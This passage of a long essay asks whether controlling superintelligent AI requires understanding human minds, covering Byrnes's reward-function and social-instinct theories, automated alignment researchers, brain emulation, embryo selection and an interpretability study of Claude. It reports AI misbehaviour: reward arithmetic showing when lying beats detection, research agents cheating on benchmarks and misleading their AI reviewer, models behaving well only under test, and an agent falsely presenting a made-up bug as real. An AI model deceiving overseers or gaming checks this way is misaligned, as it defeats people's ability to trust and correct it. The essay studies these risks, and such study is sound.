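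Hinton could correctly answer that owners and managers are all human adults who differ mostly in knowledge. No human institution has had to bridge a gap as wide as the one between a mother and a baby. *Alignment is social* treats getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others as the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies. Managers respond to outside pressure because they want their pay and fear prosecution, but a superintelligence might need nothing that people could withhold.

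Hinton's proposal is attractive because it does not rely on such pressure, but it would require people to give up most of their control. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". People would shape the machine's motives once and then depend on its goodwill. Relatives, teachers or a court may protect a neglected child, but nobody would be in a position to protect humanity from an AI that was a bad mother.

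TechCentral.ie also called the idea sexist, though not necessarily in intent. That objection is to the label, since fathers care for babies too. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls the theory strange. It also quotes Hinton, who expects the instinct to last because most caring AI mothers would not want people to die and so would not want to lose it. This makes sense for a machine that already cares, since removing the instinct would work against its aims. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a single uncaring superintelligence might cause a disaster.

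### A brain in two parts

Byrnes is working on the technical problem that Hinton left open, though he studies compassion in general and thinks love depends on separate brain circuits. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and cerebellum, starts out with random settings and learns during a person's life. The "Steering Subsystem" consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify how it works, and it supplies innate drives, such as finding pain bad and finding food good when hungry. Asterisk called his account a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature.

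Byrnes regards the innate drives as the brain's reward function. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the program more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The reward function may be only a few lines of code, but it largely determines what the program becomes good at. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the two numbers were swapped, training would make the same program extremely good at losing.

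Byrnes expects AI developers to return to systems that learn mainly through reinforcement learning, because in his view the human brain, the only known general intelligence, learns that way too. He notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week with very little instruction, whereas driverless cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Byrnes concedes that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define it differently.

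The difficulty is in choosing the rewards. A programmer might want to punish an AI for lying, but the reward function can respond only to lies that someone or something detects. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for an honest report, 3 for a lie that people believe and −10 for a lie that they detect. If p is the chance of detection, a lie earns on average

3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p.

This is more than 1 whenever p is below 2/13, or about 15%. Increasing the penalty to −100 lowers the threshold to about 2%, so the AI has to become a better liar before lying benefits it.

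Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that any system that searches for the actions that bring the most reward will exploit any gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. A system rewarded for making people happy, for instance, might drug them by force. Byrnes thinks people also learn from rewards, yet most of them are not ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, he writes that human social instincts seem to show that a reward function can produce something better. He wants to find out how these instincts work and use them as a starting point.

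### How compassion might work

Any explanation of compassion has to account for how the pattern of brain activity that comes to mean "my friend is in pain" triggers an innate reaction. Genes cannot specify that pattern in advance, because the learning part of the brain forms its own concepts. Byrnes's 2024 proposal works roughly as follows when a woman sees her friend Zoe looking miserable.

1. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal for the presence of another person. With experience, merely thinking about Zoe can switch it on too.
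2. The signal briefly draws the woman's attention away from her own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, any feeling that her cortex represents is one she associates with Zoe.
3. Her brain has already learned from her own life which patterns go with displeasure. The same learned connection now responds to Zoe's apparent displeasure and passes this information to the steering part.
4. If the steering part currently classes Zoe as a friend, it produces a negative reward. If it classes her as an enemy, it produces a positive one.
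5. The more important Zoe seems, the stronger the reward.

A simplified formula for the result is

reward = importance × attitude × feeling,

where attitude is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If Zoe's misery is −4, her importance is 2 and she is a friend (+1), the reward is −8, and the woman will feel relief if she can cheer Zoe up. If Zoe is an enemy (−1), the reward is +8 and the woman enjoys the sight.

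*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls the friendly version of the circuit "Sympathy Reward". The circuit is often active when Zoe is thinking about the woman, for example when they make eye contact. At those moments it rewards the woman for being liked, which Byrnes calls "Approval Reward". He thinks Approval Reward leads people to seek status, follow norms and take pride in their own conduct.

Nobody has found this circuit in a brain. Byrnes calls his specific examples speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where some of the neurons are. He cites an experiment in which rats released trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them, but he admits a simpler mechanism might explain this behavior, such as an innate liking for another rat's happy squeak. He says the theory needs much more experimental data, including maps of the connections between neurons.

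In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argued instead that empathy follows from the way brains learn to predict rewards, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, an AI might acquire some empathy without anyone copying a special drive, though it might still need something more to act kindly on that empathy.

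### Which human motives are worth copying

People deceive, bully and kill one another, so a faithful copy of human motives would be dangerous in a machine more powerful than any person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) would leave out bloodlust, teenage angst, and the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Mechanistic understanding would be very useful here because programmers who knew how each drive worked could keep some and omit others. A machine that learned by imitating people might pick up their cruelty along with their kindness.

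But the drives he would keep can also cause harm. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can relieve it, look away, or decide that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy. Other people can exploit sympathy by pretending to be upset. A machine with strong sympathy and no other motive might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward stops most people from forcing happiness on others, because they take pride in respecting other people's wishes. Yet a machine that sought approval might brainwash people into admiring it.

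A machine might also sympathise with the wrong things. People seem to have innate detectors for other people, but they sometimes lack sympathy for slaves and feel it for teddy bears. An AI with a similar fault could neglect people or spend resources on objects that feel nothing. Byrnes suggests using standard machine-learning methods to detect human faces and speech, but he does not claim this would determine whom the machine cares about.

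Great power could weaken even the good motives. Byrnes debates whether people are honest only because they might be caught. If so, a superintelligence certain of escaping detection would have no reason to be honest. But people can be proud of their honesty in private, and can even care how they would look to a cartoon character. He also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly humble during 30 years of great power in Singapore. One leader is weak evidence, and many others became cruel once nobody could stop them. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers get the arrangement right.

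His favourite plan in 2026 is to copy one aspect of his own temperament. The AI would dislike being confused, take pride in honesty and tell people what it had worked out about the dangers of superintelligence. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the other plans he can think of seem worse. People would still make the decisions, so they would keep more control than the babies in Hinton's analogy. But he does not particularly expect them to believe the AI if it concludes that drastic action is necessary. He writes that superhuman persuasion could help but would also be risky. An AI that could talk people into the right decision could also talk them into a wrong one, so their control would depend on its honesty.

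The scenario Byrnes is planning for weakens the prerequisite claim in another way. In it, researchers have already worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and used this knowledge to build a powerful and ruthless AI. Understanding how people think has therefore helped create the danger. The researchers still don't understand why people care about one another, and they may have only months before other groups build similar systems.

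### Norms without neuroscience

Today's language models learned many human norms without anyone copying a circuit from the brain. They first learn to predict human writing, and developers then train them with ratings and written principles. Byrnes agrees that this does not produce a ruthless machine by default, because most of the people whose writing the model learns from are not ruthless. The training is far from reliable, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company. But the norms these models have learned are evidence that engineers can influence a machine's conduct without a theory of compassion.

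Byrnes doubts the method will work for superintelligence. He argues that a system that mainly imitates people cannot go far beyond what people already know. To do that, it would need to search for whatever achieves its goals, and then the ruthlessness would return. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. For them to build a new science, as humanity did, something would have to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would have to depend on results, and that over time it would override the norms the models had learned from human writing.

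A commenter replied that a model might keep humanlike goals as it got better at pursuing them, because it would start by imitating people. The commenter added that people also invent things by pursuing results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. Byrnes answers that a model can learn what a student knows after a month of studying mathematics without learning how to make similar progress in a new subject. Anthropic's reported improvement of a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI models can already produce new mathematics. But an improved bound is much less than centuries of independent progress, so it does not show whether learned norms would survive in the box.

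### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

AI models may be able to improve the training of other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, seeking power, exploiting loopholes in a goal, and helping with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

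Five agents worked on each failure at the same time, using small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's findings, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and another AI checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

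The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each benchmark this was

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which rewards a method for improving all of them. With results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, for example, the ordinary average is about 0.60, but the geometric mean is only about 0.20. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

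For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also usually did better in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The agents relied on machine-learning methods. For instance, 98% of their proposals against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

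Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose. But the comparison favoured the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Reporting the best of so many noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

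In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some safety training, so Sonnet 5's data does not account for the whole score.

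These experiments show that machines can help correct known faults, but they do not show that a superintelligence would stay aligned. Someone had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and some may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. They also did not test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. A superintelligence might also behave well only during tests.

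The automated researchers could also misbehave. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

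For models that people can test, the study counts against the third version of the prerequisite claim, because the agents improved the models' behavior without a theory of human motives. The study leaves open whether a superintelligence would need such a theory, and Byrnes does not claim that it would. He knows of two broad approaches to giving brain-like AI good motives, and he starts from human instincts because he is more pessimistic about the other approach. He also says it would be quite surprising if copying biology were the best plan.

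## Emulating or enhancing human minds to keep pace

Byrnes would copy only a few human drives into a machine. A more ambitious plan is to copy an entire human brain and run it on a computer. Other people hope to make future generations smarter by selecting embryos, or to connect living brains to machines, so that human minds can keep up with a superintelligence. According to the fourth version of the prerequisite claim, keeping up requires understanding human cognition.

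### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the standard plan for copying a brain. It has three steps.

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope.
2. Model. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the contacts where neurons pass signals to one another. Researchers then give each part an equation for how it responds to its inputs.
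3. Run. A computer works through all the equations together, over and over, and connects the result to a robot or a virtual body that supplies senses and muscles.

An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if a friend mentioned a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

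Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a mind takes much less theory than designing one. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* compares it to playing a handheld console's games on a laptop. The programmer who writes the emulator has to know what the console's chip does with each instruction, but not how any of the games work. Similarly, someone who knew how every neuron responds to its inputs could run a copy of a brain without knowing how the brain makes plans. Scientists might learn that only afterwards, by experimenting on the copy.

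### A familiar kind of mind

An emulated person would have human motives, including whatever makes most people care about one another, so nobody would have to find the circuit that Byrnes is looking for. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, note that people have experience dealing with minds like their own. A project could also pick someone with a long record of honesty, as organisations do when filling sensitive posts.

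Mineault and colleagues would rather copy selected human strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, than copy everything. People fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Even a copy of Gandhi might behave badly if it was inaccurate, or if it had different experiences from the original, as identical twins can lead very different lives. Copying only selected strengths avoids some human faults, but it needs more theory than copying the whole brain, because someone has to work out what produces each strength.

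An emulated person could also have power that no human has ever had. On hardware a thousand times faster than a brain, the emulation would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours, and its owner could make thousands of copies. Honesty in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would use such power. The emulation could itself become a superintelligence that other people had to control. They would at least have a rough idea of what it wanted, and they could run it slowly at first, although it might be wrong to treat a conscious person this way.

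### From a worm to a fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work, but AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet simulated a worm that behaved like the real one. The models are improving. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one from 2024 that reproduces the worm's zigzag movement, and another that can predict its neurons' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

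One difficulty is that a map of synapses leaves out some of the signaling between neurons. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, researchers activated neurons in living worms and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

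In 2024 scientists completed a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Another group turned it into a working model. The details come from the Russian article *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?", Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). In the model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets to zero. A neuron with 30 contacts onto its neighbour has three times the effect of one with 10. All the neurons have the same threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's own.

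When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis, as flies do when they touch something sweet. They also tested the model's predictions about particular neurons on living flies, and some were right and some were wrong.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published its brain model, which was based on the 2024 model, but not the new part that connected it to a body. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers.

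Brain maps are improving quickly. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by Google, the Janelia research campus and others. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

Eon hopes to emulate a mouse, whose brain has 70 million neurons, within two years. The largest detailed map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a complete map would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct the mapping software's mistakes, but suggests that five years and $100 million might now be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal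 size, so that light microscopes can show its details, and label neurons in different colours. AI software can also do much of the checking. At the lower price per neuron, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $140 billion.

Recording a brain at work is harder than mapping it, because microscopes can take years to image a preserved brain but must capture a living brain's activity as it happens. Nobody has recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and applying the result to larger brains. Nobody knows how well it would apply to humans.

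### The cost of not knowing which details matter

AI Impacts found estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain that range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations a second. The mathematician John von Neumann made the lowest estimate in 1958. Another fairly low estimate, 10^12 to 10^15, comes from calculating how much computing would do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, and scaling that up to the whole brain. This method estimates the power needed to perform the brain's tasks rather than to copy its parts.

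Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the cost of copying at several levels of detail. They multiplied the number of things to keep track of by the operations that each one needs per step and the number of steps per second. For single molecules, the calculation is

10^25 molecules × 10^3 operations × 10^15 steps a second = 10^43 operations a second.

The table gives some of their results, with the years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power. The earlier year in each row is based on the past rate of improvement in supercomputers, and the later year on the slower rate for ordinary computers.

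| What the computer keeps track of | Operations a second | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| the firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| voltages and currents in small parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| the chemicals in each part as well | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| every molecule | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

(Their inputs for the second row actually multiply to 10^19, which makes little difference on this scale.)

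The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. A computer's designer can ignore the exact currents in a chip because all that matters is whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it because the smallest eddies affect the largest. They conclude that emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it too. Chaos in the brain makes a clean separation less likely, though an emulation would only have to behave as the person might have, not match them second by second.

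Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report guessed that emulating a brain would require the level of detail in the second, third or fourth row of the table. The computing power needed varies ten-million-fold across those rows. Zanichelli and colleagues considered the required level of detail unresolved in 2025.

Theory can therefore save computing power. Researchers who understood exactly what a group of neurons does could replace the group with a short program. Without that understanding, they have to copy every neuron, and if they don't understand neurons well enough, they have to copy the chemistry inside each one. Mineault and colleagues cite models of up to 50,000 detailed neurons that needed about 500 hours on one processor core to simulate each second of activity. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of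 a human brain would take a million cores about six weeks. Simpler models need far less computing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single modern AI chip is already fast enough to run a simplified mouse brain but has too little memory to hold it.

Emulation gives only partial support to the claim that controlling superintelligent systems requires understanding human cognition. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation requires some understanding of how the brain's parts work, because without it researchers would not know what to measure and could not test the result. But this is knowledge of cells and chemicals, and people could have all of it without being able to explain how anyone thinks.

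### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection needs even less theory. Couples who have fertility treatment often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of large numbers of people. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The standard approximation for the average gain is

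gain = i(n) × SD × √(R²/2).

Here i(n) is how far the best of n embryos is expected to be above the average, in standard deviations. SD is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and R² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54, so a score that predicts 5% of the variation gives

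1.54 × 15 × √(0.05/2) ≈ 3.7 points.

Published estimates are similar. *Embryo selection*, an analysis on the writer Gwern's website, estimated a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and the best score available in 2016. It put the maximum at about 9 points, for a score that captured all of the 33% of variation it attributed to common variants. The formula gives 9.4 for such a score. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is sceptical of the method, reports that an existing score predicts 4.9% of the variation in IQ, very close to the figure in the example. It simulated 100,000 families using a better score than any yet available and found a gain of 6 points.

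Choosing from more embryos helps little. Choosing from 100 instead of ten raises i(n) only to 2.51 and the gain only to 5.9 points. Laboratories might one day make eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, which would let them select over several generations without waiting for children to grow up, but nobody has done this in humans.

The real gain could also be smaller than the formula suggests. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* warns that the scores rest on correlations and work less well in some populations and environments than in others. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that clinics in some countries already offer screening for disease risk. But the evidence comes mostly from modelling rather than from children born after screening, according to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review.

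A small average gain in IQ would have a larger effect on the number of exceptional people. If every child gained 3.7 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would more than double, from about 0.13% to 0.3%. This would matter if a few unusually able researchers were likely to solve the problem of controlling AI. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) predicted that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

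The method relies on statistical association, so neither the laboratory nor the parents need to know what any of the genetic variants does in the brain. Sheep breeders likewise improved their flocks with nothing but a set of scales. If the method works at all, it refutes the claim that people must understand cognition before they can raise human ability. But a few IQ points would not let anyone keep up with a superintelligence, so a defender of the claim could still argue that much larger gains need a theory of cognition.

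### Connecting brains to computers

Adults would not have to wait for a new generation if they could improve their own brains. A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain or sends signals into it, usually through implanted electrodes. People with paralysis have used these implants to move a cursor or to speak through a computer. The software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements, so its designers need a predictive model, not an explanation of thought.

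Giving a healthy person new abilities is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best probes can record several thousand neurons at once. That is roughly one in 20 million of the neurons in a human brain. A healthy person can already read a computer's answers on a screen, and to improve on that, an implant would have to deliver information in a form the brain could use directly. Nobody knows what form that would be for an abstract idea. Mechanistic understanding may matter more here than for embryo selection, though engineers might also find a way by trial and error.

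Even a very good implant might not keep people in charge. If the attached machine did most of the thinking, its user would still need some way to check the results. The connection could also give a hostile system a new way to influence the user.

### Decades for people, years for machines

A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Emulation may be no quicker, since the Asimov Press essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, not the next few years. By comparison, three and a half years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Even if superintelligence came 20 years later than Alexandr Wang thought, the child would still be a teenager when it arrived.

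Progress in AI also speeds up some of this work. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the drop partly to AI software. But software cannot shorten the wait for enhancement methods that depend on children growing up.

For this reason, some people who favour enhancement also want AI development to slow down or stop. Yudkowsky has suggested making people more intelligent during a halt, so they have a better chance of solving the problem. OpenAI has proposed limits that could loosen as human capabilities grow, but they would loosen very slowly if that growth had to come from embryo selection. A halt to research on general AI would not have to cover the programs that trace neurons, so brain mapping could continue.

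Others doubt that enhancement would help. The Asimov Press author first studied emulation because he hoped that minds copied from people would share human values, but he has become less sure of this because AI is moving so fast. A slowdown would have to last decades to make a difference, and governments that could hold AI back for that long would already have a way of staying in control that does not depend on anyone becoming more intelligent.

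People with enhanced intelligence would not necessarily work on safety either. Some would probably join AI companies and help to build a superintelligence sooner. Brain emulation research could also speed up AI development, since Sandberg and Bostrom expected its partial results to be useful for building AI. Engineers might be able to use a half-finished brain map to build the kind of AI that Byrnes fears before anyone could copy a human mind.

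## Using theories of the human mind to read AI models

AI developers can read every number inside a language model, but there are billions of them, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Similarly, a complete map of a brain would not show what its owner was thinking. According to the fifth version of the prerequisite claim, people need to understand human cognition to work out what is going on inside a model.

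A study from Anthropic is a good test of whether theories of the human mind can help us read AI models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) took a theory of human consciousness and looked inside Claude for something similar to what the theory describes.

### Global workspace theory

People are unaware of most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the examples of adjusting posture, controlling breathing and turning lines and curves into words. People can describe a small part of their brain's activity, hold it in mind and reason with it.

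In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. When a piece of information enters a shared "global workspace", all of them can use it. For example, a driver may stay in lane without thinking about it. But if a ball rolls into the road, the sight of it becomes available to the processes that control braking, recall that children chase balls, and produce a shout. In his theory, people can report what is in the workspace because the processes that produce speech also have access to it.

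In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe two signs of such a workspace in people. The first is "ignition". When a picture is just strong enough to notice, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain after about a quarter of a second, but a slightly fainter picture causes only local activity that soon dies away. The second is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory.

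### Finding the words a model is ready to use

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and the model uses the final list to produce its next word. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the patterns in these lists that represent things the model could put into words, because a person's ability to report something is the usual sign that it has entered their workspace.

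They built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in its numbers affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and J is the table of average effects, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

scores = W × J × h,

where W is the model's own table for turning the final list into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the ones that the layer's contents would typically lead the model to use, now or later.

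Averaging over passages removes effects that depend on one particular passage. Suppose a change raises the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three passages. The average is 2, so the lens counts the change as a sign of "spider". If another change raises the score by 6 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, the average is zero and the lens does not count it.

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens detects the J-space. About 25 are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The lens shows little of interest in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the word the model is about to write. In the layers between, it often shows words that appear in neither the text nor the answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about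 a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

### Changing the contents

A model may contain information that it does not use, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether altering the J-space changed Claude's answers. To swap two words, they measured how strongly each was present and exchanged the amounts. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the swap would give "spider" 1 and "ant" 5 and leave everything else the same. Swapping these words while Claude was working out how many legs the animal that spins webs has changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

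The J-space also affected the model's answers much more than its size suggests. For 90 such questions, the researchers used another method to find the model's representation of the hidden step, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although it made up about 10–15% of the representation. Swapping the outside part changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

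If the J-space works like a human workspace, routine tasks should not depend on it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
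| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | yes | yes |

They got similar results with eight passages. They also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every point in a text. At the heaviest setting, Claude could answer almost no questions with a hidden step, but it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions and telling positive reviews from negative ones.

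The evidence that one pattern serves many purposes is weaker. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked least often, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens does not capture them properly.

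Gurnee and colleagues also looked for something like ignition by feeding the model a blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the model's activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they were close to the activations for one country or the other.

The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and they do not claim to have found everything the human theory describes. They have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. Loops between brain regions can keep a thought active, whereas a model's layers run only once for each piece of text it writes.

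Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some of the model's representations are privileged. They are less sure that these form a single system, because different ones might become available through unrelated mechanisms. They also note that the lens selects patterns with large effects on what the model writes, so the patterns' wide influence inside the model is partly to be expected. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

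### What the human theory contributed

Global workspace theory guided what to look for and which results to expect, but the evidence came from measuring and altering the model. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would still change the model's answer from 8 to 6 even if neuroscientists abandoned the theory.

The theory was still useful. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test of whether people can deliberately hold back an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and told it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but when told to name a different one, Claude wrongly named France about five times as often. An engineer with no background in psychology might not have thought of this experiment.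 Dehaene and Naccache add that rival theories of consciousness offer fewer concrete suggestions about what to look for, though they have an interest in favoring their own theory.

The study also led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on tasks where an AI agent had made up a software bug and the model had to report on progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, on a scale from 0 (admitting the bug was made up) to 1 (presenting it as real). It rose to 0.22 when they removed words related to ethics from the J-space. The method was based on the idea that the model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak. The researchers learned this from the model, not from the human brain, whose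 workspace also holds images and planned movements.

Researchers could have found much of this without the theory. The new lens refines an older tool, the logit lens, which leaves out J and applies W directly to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens reveals much of the same structure, though less reliably. They cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who used it to find the hidden step in a question and change the answer.

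Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2024 study by Karvonen that depended even less on ideas about the mind. It found that a language model trained on chess games written as lists of moves had developed an internal representation of the 8-by-8 board and an estimate of the opponent's Elo rating. Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict a known fact, such as whether a knight is on a certain square, from a model's internal numbers. If the formula also works on new games, the numbers contain that fact. A researcher needs to know the rules of chess to do this, but not how a grandmaster thinks.

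These results refute the fifth version of the prerequisite claim if it means that people can learn nothing important about a model's workings without a theory of human cognition. They do not show that people could fully understand a superintelligence without such a theory, since nobody fully understands even today's large models.

### Human-like or alien

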